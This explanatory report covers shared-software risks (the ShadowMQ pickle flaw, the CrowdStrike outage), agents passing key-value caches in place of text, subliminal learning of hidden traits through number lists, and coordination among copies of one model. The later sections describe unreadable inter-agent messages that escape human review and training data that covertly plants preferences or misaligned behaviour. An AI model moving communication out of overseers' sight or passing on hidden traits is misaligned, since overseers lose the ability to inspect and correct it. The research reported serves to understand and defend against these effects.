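Fixing a library also protects only the programs that use the faulty part. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers of ZeroMQ's Python library addressed the pickle problem in the library too. That change could not protect the parts of SGLang that the CERT Coordination Center described in 2026, because SGLang's own code called pickle directly in those parts.

Automatic updates would deliver repairs much faster, but they would deliver mistakes just as fast. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs in the core of the operating system and watches for attacks. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million machines.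 Airlines cancelled thousands of flights as a result.

The shared dependency had delivered the bad update to everyone within minutes, but the correction spread much more slowly. A computer that crashed every time it started often couldn't stay on long enough to download anything, so technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. The repair had to be made 8.5 million times, much as if each customer had owned a separate copy.

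CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such updates in stages. If the first stage had reached 1% of the machines and engineers had stopped there after seeing the crashes, the fault would have disabled about 85,000 computers. With staged release, everyone still uses the same product, but not everyone gets a new version on the same day. Maintainers of AI libraries can do something similar by publishing a trial version first. They have less control than CrowdStrike over who installs which version, but this also makes a bad release unlikely to reach all their users within an hour.

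### The argument over monoculture

Security specialists argued about the dangers of widely shared software long before inference servers existed. In September 2003, when Windows ran on well over 90% of personal computers, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called its dominance a threat to national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case, published the report. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after co-writing it (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, CIO Insight, 2006).

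A worm is a program that breaks into one computer and uses it to attack others. If the computers differ, the worm needs a separate way into each kind, but if nearly all run the same system, whatever worked on the first will work on the next. Geer and colleagues call this cascade failure and give the Nimda and Slammer worms as examples. They point out that spare machines don't protect against it. A second server helps when the first breaks down by chance, but an attack that can reach both will disable both if they share a flaw, so the second would have to be a different kind of server to survive.

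"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. It also proposed that Microsoft publish its interfaces so that competing products could work with its own. In this report's terms, it recommended that organisations share interface standards but use different code.

Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a global security risk but found both the paper and the press coverage unsatisfying. Dave Aucsmith, who then worked at Microsoft, gave a fuller reply in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a security magazine piece in which he and Geer set out their opposing positions. Aucsmith argued that diversity is expensive, because a company has to buy, maintain and write software for every system it uses, and that the extra complexity is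 also a burden. He pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet to save money, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

He also addressed the comparison with biology, noting that organisms differ in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry because it works well. Computers could likewise share standard interfaces but use different antivirus software and firewalls.

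The CrowdStrike outage is a problem for that last suggestion, because the software that failed was itself a defence. Many companies had bought the same security program, Falcon, and it disabled their machines more effectively than most attackers could have. Computers running macOS or Linux were unaffected that day even if they had Falcon installed, which supports Geer and colleagues. But their 50% limit would have done little to prevent the outage. According to Microsoft, the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all those running Windows. The damage was so great because many of them did essential work at airlines, hospitals and banks, and a limit on market share doesn't take into account what each machine does.

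ShadowMQ exposes a different weakness in the limit. Suppose half of an industry ran vLLM and the other half SGLang. This would appear to be the diversity that Geer and colleagues wanted, yet both halves could have had the same unsafe file. A company that kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM could have been in the same position without knowing it. To judge how different two programs are, someone has to trace where their code came from, and they can't count on finding a comment at the top of a file that identifies the source.

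Their account of cascade failure fits the vLLM flaw better. According to the CVE entry, an attacker who had taken over the main machine in an affected installation could use the flaw to take over the others. All the machines ran the same software, so adding more would have given the attacker more to take over. This cascade would be within one company's installation and far smaller than Slammer's.

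### When a second product helps

Besides costing more, diversity can increase risk, depending on what a failure does. Suppose a company runs two inference servers, and each product has a 5% chance in a given year of a flaw that lets an attacker in. If both servers run the same product, one flaw opens both, so the chance of losing at least one server and the chance of losing both are each 5%. With two unrelated products, the chance of losing both falls to 5% × 5% = 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, because either product could have a flaw.

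Running two different products is better if one working server is enough to keep the business going. In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, an airline with some check-in computers on another system could have continued at a slower pace. Two products are worse if a single break-in does most of the harm. Oligo warns that an attacker who controlled one inference server could steal customers' data or move on to other systems, and the unaffected server would do little to limit that harm. If the two products share copied code, the company has to maintain both, and one flaw may still let an attacker into both.

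Defenders of common software also argue that rival products divide the attention of the people who look for flaws. ShadowMQ partly supports this argument. Oligo's researchers had to report the same mistake to project after project, and SGLang's maintainers were not answering the CERT Coordination Center in May or July 2026. If all six servers had shared one well-run messaging library, only one reviewer would have had to notice the problem. But popularity alone doesn't guarantee that someone will notice. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, Nvidia, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and the unsafe code still survived.

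Slammer shows that finding and repairing a flaw may still not be enough. Geer and colleagues note that the patch was already six months old when the worm struck. Microsoft was releasing a patch about every six days, and many users could not keep up or feared that a patch would break something. Automatic updates later largely solved the problem of late patches, but one from CrowdStrike broke many of its customers' systems.

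Some kinds of diversity place almost no burden on users. In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the location of code in a computer's memory, so that an attack relying on a fixed location would fail on most machines. CIO Insight reports that Geer felt "total vindication". This technique makes each running copy of the same product slightly different. It would not have stopped an attack through ShadowMQ, because a server that rebuilds an attacker's pickle message carries out the instructions in it wherever the server's code is in memory.

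The easiest protection against a flaw in one inference server may be to switch to another, which shared model definitions and request formats make simpler. In July 2026, an SGLang user facing an unpatched flaw could have moved to vLLM with relatively little work if the model was defined in Transformers and the user's programs used a request format that both servers accept. The move would help only if vLLM lacked the flaw, so the user would first have to check which project had copied from the other.

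## Models with the same base: passing internal states and hidden traits

Moving an agent from SGLang to vLLM changes the program that runs its model but not the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. When two agents' models have the same weights, the numbers those models calculate have the same meaning in both, so one agent can sometimes use the other's intermediate results without translating them into words. Shared weights can also expose a model to hidden influence, because a model trained on another's output can acquire traits that no reader would find in that output.

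### What a model stores as it reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which uses the model's weights to calculate a new list. Researchers call the numbers in these new lists activations. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas the activations depend on the text. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, each list has 1,024 numbers.

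Each layer also calculates two lists for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to work out how much of each earlier value to use. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the inference server keeps them in a key-value cache instead of calculating them again.

A second copy of the model can load this cache and continue as if it had read the text itself. A model with different weights generally can't, because nothing in training ensures that the 500th number in a list means the same thing in two separately trained models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that even two models from the same family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, had caches that were far apart. Different models built on the same base model are an intermediate case. *Cache-to-Cache* mentions DroidSpeak,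 a 2024 system that reuses caches between such models.

### Agents that pass caches instead of text

When agents communicate in text, the first has to write out its reasoning token by token, and the second has to turn the text back into activations. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, remove both steps. In one version of their method, LatentMAS, four agents built on the same model work on a question in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

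1. The planner reads the question and its instructions. It calculates activations up to the last layer as usual, but doesn't convert them into a word.
2. The software multiplies the last layer's list by a fixed matrix, which adjusts the numbers to what the first layer normally receives, and feeds the result back in as if it were the next token. Each repetition of this step produces what Zou and colleagues call a latent thought. Accuracy was highest with about 40 to 80 of them.
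3. The software copies the planner's key-value cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn. Only the solver writes text.

None of this requires training. Zou and colleagues prove that an agent gets the same result from a cache as it would from processing the earlier agent's inputs again, but the proof assumes that both agents use the same model. For agents with differently shaped layers, they suggest a trained adapter. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which develops the approach further, still uses one model for all four of its agents.

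They also argue that a latent thought can hold much more than a token. Suppose a list of *d* numbers encodes *d* features, each of which can be positive, negative or absent. There are then 3^*d* possible lists, while a token is one of *V* entries in the model's vocabulary. Expressing any possible list in text takes at least *d* × log 3 / log *V* tokens, which is about 236 for Qwen3-4B. This is a limit on what a list could represent under that assumption, and it doesn't measure how much useful information a model puts there.

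The measured gains are much smaller. Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single model and with the same team passing text, on nine tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. The table gives four of the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | One model | Team passing text | Team passing caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
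| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 64.8%, 1,064 s | 69.5%, 3,628 s | 74.6%, 1,275 s |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0%, 421 s | 53.3%, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 688 s |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the last gain over text is one more correct answer. Across all tests, teams passing caches were about four times as fast as teams passing text. They were also more accurate, by an average of 2.8% when the agents worked in turn and 4.6% when specialists worked separately and another agent combined their answers.

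The paper's most prominent accuracy figure, 14.6%, is the gain over a single model, and most of that gain comes from using a team rather than from passing caches instead of text. On the six general tests with three sizes of Qwen3, teams passing caches in turn averaged about 8.5 percentage points above a single model, compared with about 7.1 points for teams passing text.

Passing caches alone may not improve accuracy. When Zou and colleagues had the agents reason in text but communicate through caches, accuracy on the first three tests in the table was 90.1%, 71.2% and 68.0%, each lower than for the team that used text throughout. Accuracy improved only when the agents also reasoned without words, so the gain in speed is the stronger result.

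However, passing caches moves much more data than passing text. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested cache passing with Qwen3-4B on problems in which each specialist agent had part of the evidence and a coordinator gave the answer. Passing caches took an estimated 2.4 seconds, against 3.0 for text, but moved an average of 279 megabytes. That amount is reasonable between agents on one machine, but much less so between agents at separate businesses, such as a restaurant and its supplier.

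### A converter between different models

Fu and colleagues used a neural network as a converter in place of common weights. Two models, a sharer and a receiver, both read the question. The converter pairs the layers of their caches, starting with the last. For each pair, it translates the sharer's numbers, combines them with the receiver's and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A learned switch for each layer determines whether to add anything there. The receiver then writes the answer.

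Fu and colleagues trained the converter on 500,000 examples of instructions and answers, keeping the weights of both models fixed. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer, the converter had 478 million parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver. Each pair of models needs its own converter.

They tested three sharers on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including one in Chinese. With the converter, accuracy was 9.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than with the receiver alone, and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sharer wrote the receiver a text analysis of the question. The converter was also 1.5 to 14 times as fast as text. The largest speed-up overstates the converter's advantage, because that sharer often failed to follow its instructions and wrote at great length.

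Fu and colleagues ran two more comparisons that help to show whether a shared base is necessary if a converter can connect different models. In one, they trained the receiver further without any sharer. In the other, they trained a converter between the receiver and a copy of itself.

| Arrangement, with Qwen3-0.6B as receiver | Average accuracy on the four tests |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
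| Receiver trained further, no sharer | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B, no extra training | 42.6% |
| Converted cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Converted cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

With a different model as the sharer, the score was only 1.6 points higher than with a copy of the receiver, so a good part of the gain over text may come from the extra training, which the text version did not have. The different model presumably did slightly better because it had learned some things that the receiver had not.

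The converter also doesn't fully replace common weights. When Fu and colleagues removed the receiver's own cache and used only the translated one, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, well below the receiver's accuracy alone. The translated cache was useful as a supplement to the receiver's own cache. A copy of the sender can load the original cache exactly and continue from it without a converter, but agents that share a base may have less to add to each other's work.

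These experiments used small models answering self-contained questions and did not test whether agents with different jobs choose compatible actions. In *CooperBench*, agents failed to account for plans they had already received in clear text. A richer channel might help if the text had left something out, but there is no evidence yet that it would make agents account for the plans they receive.

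### Messages that people cannot read

People can read the text messages agents exchange and check afterwards who told whom what, but they can't read a cache, which is a huge table of numbers. If the solver gives a wrong answer, an engineer can't look for the mistake by reading the planner's message.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debugging mode in which each agent also writes a text response from the same instructions and cache, while the latent thoughts go to the next agent as usual. In one example question about toys, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and the price of a red car comes next. The refiner's text wrongly included the car in the price of the doll. The solver made the same error and gave a total of $54 instead of $50.

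Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the latent thoughts. The text and the final answer were usually right or wrong on the same questions, but a hard question could cause both to fail for different reasons. The text could also leave out something that the cache passed on, because it is a second response to the same material.

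Fu and colleagues suggest that unreadable messages could let models share information without exposing the text. This protection may be weak, since anyone with the same model could presumably load the cache and ask questions about it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Readable text can also carry information that its readers miss. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. The basic experiment has five steps:

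1. Researchers give a model a standing instruction such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might reply with 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers take another copy of the original model, the student, and train it on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
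5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, with the question worded in many ways. For comparison, they put the same questions to a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

In many cases, the student names the teacher's animal much more frequently than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

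OpenAI no longer offers the service used to train those GPT-4 models, so independent researchers have turned to models with public weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher and confirmed the general result for Qwen2.5-7B. In a later test with politicians instead of animals, a student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student.

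They also trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50, so a person checking the lists would have had little chance of noticing a difference.

The effect varies with the trait, the type of training data and the model. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Transfer was generally weaker when the teachers produced chess moves instead of numbers. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait, and van der Weijden and colleagues could not identify the reason.

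### When the training method matters

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a smaller set of added ones. Its rank sets how many independent directions the change to the model's weights can take. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA, partly because they found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights.

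Feng, Springer and colleagues disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). With 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with LoRA at the lowest rank did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights produced strong transfer too. They suggest that learning a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising every list, so restricting the training or adding data makes the student more likely to learn the preference.

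This makes it hard to declare a set of training data safe. The same lists could have almost no effect in one company's training process and a large effect in another's. In these experiments, restricting how much a model could change, a seemingly sensible precaution, made the transfer stronger.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

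Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let *J* be the table showing how much a slight change in each weight changes each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. In the simplest case, a small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size.

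Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's change:

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. This means that imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, can't move the student in the opposite direction. If the student starts from different weights, its table differs from the teacher's, so the two no longer combine into a square and the result may be positive or negative.

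The argument holds for small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough to name a different animal. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the experiments the teacher only has an instruction, so its weights are the same as the student's and Δ is zero.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the transfer from these prompted teachers. They computed the average change the instruction made to the teacher's activations, a list of numbers called a steering vector. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction and trained a student on the numbers that model generated, much of the same transfer occurred. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the transfer almost disappeared.

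Training had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) likewise found that students trained on data from a steered teacher shifted along the vector used to steer the teacher, in the same layers.

On this account, subliminal learning depends on a shared base for much the same reason cache passing does. The vector that represents a love of cats in one model has no fixed meaning in another. Blank and colleagues found that a trait vector from OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

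Researchers still disagree about parts of the explanation. Blank and colleagues claimed that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales the change to each weight separately, but Feng and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Morgulis and Hewitt all obtained transfer without one.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies alone could transfer the trait. They drew new lists at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies with larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Different models may therefore pick up the trait from different features of the data.

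### Tests with different bases

Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result for a skill instead of a preference. They taught a teacher model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. In one set-up, a student with the same base reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, 32.5 percentage points above the base model. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

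Tang and colleagues, however, found that transfer can occur between different models. They used two families of small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in probability among those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
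|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
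| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but it was by far the strongest within one model. The medians overstate transfer in the other rows because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models also needed such long training that the students became worse at ordinary language. In OLMo, shared starting weights helped no more than shared training text, so starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

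Transfer between models is easier when the data contains more than numbers. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A teacher with a preference for bears passed it on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, partly because the probabilities included those for words such as "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

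Feng and colleagues report that ordinary answers from a biased teacher can influence a student with a different base, but that people and language models can often find traces of the teacher's preference in those answers. A different base seems to protect well against signals that have no meaning outside the teacher's own model, but much less against a preference faintly present in the words themselves.

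### Training and conversation

In all these experiments, the student model acquires the trait through training, which changes its weights. Receiving a list of numbers in an ordinary message doesn't change an agent's weights, so the experiments give no reason to think that two agents negotiating over A2A will acquire each other's hidden preferences from the numbers they exchange.

A conversation can become training data later, though, if a developer saves the messages and trains a model on them, and then it matters whether the models share a base. DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models on the output of R1, which had a different base, so one would expect little transfer of hidden traits, although those models could still learn any habit that was visible in the text. A company that uses one version of its model to write training data for the next is more exposed if both start from the same base.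 Filtering out every mention of an unwanted trait would not be enough, and the company would also have to test the new model for the trait after training.

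## Copies of one model in games of matching and avoiding

Two agents with the same model can act alike without communicating. If a model usually answers "Paris" when someone asks it to name a city, two copies will usually both answer "Paris". This helps if the agents are trying to meet but is a problem if they are supposed to search different cities.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They asked people and language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three sets of rules. Under the first, any valid answer was good enough. Under the second, subjects won a reward only if they gave the same answer as another subject, and under the third, only if they gave a different one. Subjects could not communicate with each other.

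The 301 people, recruited online in the United States, each answered under one set of rules and could win a dollar. For the models, the reward was only a sentence in the prompt. Each of 16 models answered every question 50 times under each set of rules, each time in a new conversation, for 28,800 answers in all. Ballestero and colleagues then calculated the agreement rate, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same.

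### Focal points and two kinds of monoculture

Suppose two people each call heads or tails and win if their calls match. The rules favor neither side, yet most people call heads, so they usually win. An option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff is called a focal point, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is much less useful if the two people must make different calls, because heads stands out to both of them and neither knows who should call it.

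People may give the same answer because they have the same habits, or because each thinks about what the other is likely to say. Ballestero and colleagues make a similar distinction for models. Primary monoculture is the similarity of their answers when they have no incentive to match or differ, which the first set of rules measures. Strategic monoculture is the adjustment they make when they are rewarded for matching or differing.

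The models did more than repeat their habits when they had to match. When any positive number would do, they chose 7 most often, and only 5.8% of their answers were 1. When they had to match, 78.8% were 1. Their most common city also changed from Tokyo to Paris.

| Who answered | Agreement when any answer would do | Agreement when matching paid | Agreement when differing paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
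| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of one model were more than twice as good as people at matching. But when they had to give different answers, they gave the same answer nearly eight times as often as people did. Replacing a copy with a different model lowered success at matching by 19 percentage points and raised success at avoiding by 18.

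Models varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma3-27B gave matching answers 93% of the time when it was supposed to give different ones, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason in writing before they answer were better at avoiding, on average, and about as good as the others at matching. Three of the 16 models, including both from Anthropic, matched slightly less often when matching was rewarded than when it wasn't. All the answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

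When the models had to give different answers, they mostly wrote in their reasoning about choosing something obscure. This is a sensible plan, but copies of a model tend to find the same things obscure. When the models had to name a letter that another model would not, Q made up 33% of all their answers. The most common letter among people was A, at 7% of answers.

### Why the same habit helps and hurts

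Suppose a model has three possible answers and gives them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two independent copies agree with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66.

The copies win 66% of matching games and 34% of avoiding games. If each copy chose at random among the three answers, with equal probability, they would agree with probability 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and so win 33% of matching games and 67% of avoiding games. A model that always gave the same answer would win every matching game against its copy and lose every avoiding game.

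A player who picks uniformly at random among *n* answers has a 1/*n* chance of winning the matching game and an (*n* − 1)/*n* chance of winning the avoiding game, whatever the other player does. No other strategy guarantees a better chance in either game. With the 26 letters of the alphabet, the chances are about 4% and 96%. Avoiding should therefore be much easier, but copies of the same model succeeded about equally often in both games, 72% of the time at matching and 73% at avoiding.

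Two players with different favourite answers can avoid matching more often than they would by choosing at random, even if neither randomises well. If a second model gave the three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it would agree with the first only 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 17% of the time.

### Randomness and knowledge of the partner

The obvious way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature setting, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the highest and lowest settings. The lowest setting increased agreement under all three sets of rules. The highest reduced it, though not by a statistically significant amount. Raising the temperature to help with avoiding also makes matching harder, so the right setting depends on which game the agent is playing.

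Direct instructions to randomise worked better. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time instead of 27%. The models therefore had plenty of answers available, but their picks still favoured the same answers, since uniformly random picks from those lists would have agreed only about 2% of the time. Agreement fell to 4% when one copy used the list and the other answered in the usual way, presumably because the copies were following different procedures.

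In the main experiment, the prompt described the partner as another language model. Describing it as an identical copy raised agreement by about two percentage points in the matching game and lowered it by about two in the avoiding game, but neither change was statistically significant. Calling the partner "another person" made no significant difference either. Models that don't reason in writing did get better at avoiding when the prompt mentioned a copy. However, an agent that knows its partner thinks alike can't work out from that alone which of the two should choose differently.

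In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner ran the same model, then had them play a range of games, some of which, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, also involve a conflict between the players' interests. Several smaller models with public weights scored close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in almost every two-player game. But the experiment assigned the copies the roles of Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see those numbers, a simple rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have been enough, so the models that did well may have relied on the labels more than on reasoning about a copy.

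Labels can also hinder coordination. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents had to elect a leader. Showing the agents which model family each member belonged to increased the number of rounds by about 40%, and groups of 25 succeeded about 15% less often. The agents formed factions based on the labels, even when the labels were false.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

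Deployed agents don't have to guess what their copies will do, because an engineer can give them separate tasks. Carlini found that keeping the tasks separate still takes some care when he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one program at Anthropic (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). An agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored their work accepted the first claim and made the second agent choose again.

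This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the agents' compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

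Ordinary code chose the files at random, so no model had to randomise. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) argues that identical agents with identical information can't reliably take different actions without a source of randomness. Taking turns doesn't avoid the problem, because the agents still have to decide who goes first.

Randomness alone becomes less effective as the number of agents grows. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, derive the best chance that *N* agents choosing independently from the same distribution over *K* targets all pick different ones. It is

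(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

For two agents, this is the (*n* − 1)/*n* given above. For five agents and five tasks, it is 3.8%, so almost every attempt would leave at least one task undone.

### Roles, messages and claims

Assigning roles can make copies of a model act differently, but only if the roles determine who does what. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, and at temperature zero the pair never finished in time. Both agents chose the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

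Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped only partly. Predictions were more than 90% accurate when both agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the balls. Yuan and colleagues then asked each agent to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, then take the share that fitted its role. Across their tests, this raised the success rate from 71.1% to 99.6%. The agents' similarity helped here because both tended to arrive at the same division.

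Messages can also break a tie if the copies exchange more than one round of them. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a puzzle in which five diners sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck like this in 90% of runs without messages and 86.7% with one round of messages before each move. With three rounds, they never got stuck in 20 runs. After a single round, all five can change their plans at once and clash again.

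Either of two simple instructions also eliminated the problem, without any messages between agents. One was to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork. The other was for agents in even-numbered seats to start with the right fork and those in odd-numbered seats with the left. Each instruction was tested in only 20 runs, so the true failure rate could still be several per cent, but an instruction takes much less computation than three rounds of conversation.

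In software projects, agents can duplicate work if one agent's claim on a task doesn't stop the others from starting it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that shared their notes and, within 13 minutes, twice built the same feature. The second time, one had posted a note claiming the work, but the other would have seen the claim only by rereading the right note. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a stricter procedure. An agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 milliseconds for all copies of the task list to update, and starts only if its name is still there. If two agents write at once, a fixed rule picks the winner, so at most one can hold the task.

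A central planner can divide the work before any agent starts. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a planner gave agents separate parts of the code and merged each part before the parts that relied on it. This raised the number of clean merges from one in nine to nine in nine. The paper attributes the gain to how the planner allocated the work, not to the models' reasoning. However, people had to specify in advance which parts of the code each task would touch, which is often hard to know.

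### Crowds on the road

Nobody can assign tasks this way when the agents work for different people who all want the same road. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied this situation in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, using 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini that each chose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers took a road, their journey took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent knew its own recent journey times, and all received the same daily report.

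| Daily report | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's journey time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without a report, nearly all the agents switched roads together every day. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road, because each avoided the crowd it expected on the other. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, each agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes, but could have taken 26 if it alone had switched. The pattern lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs. If each agent had chosen its road by a fair coin flip, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes.

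Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced. Of 100 agents, also in groups of 20, 98 almost always avoided the recommended road.

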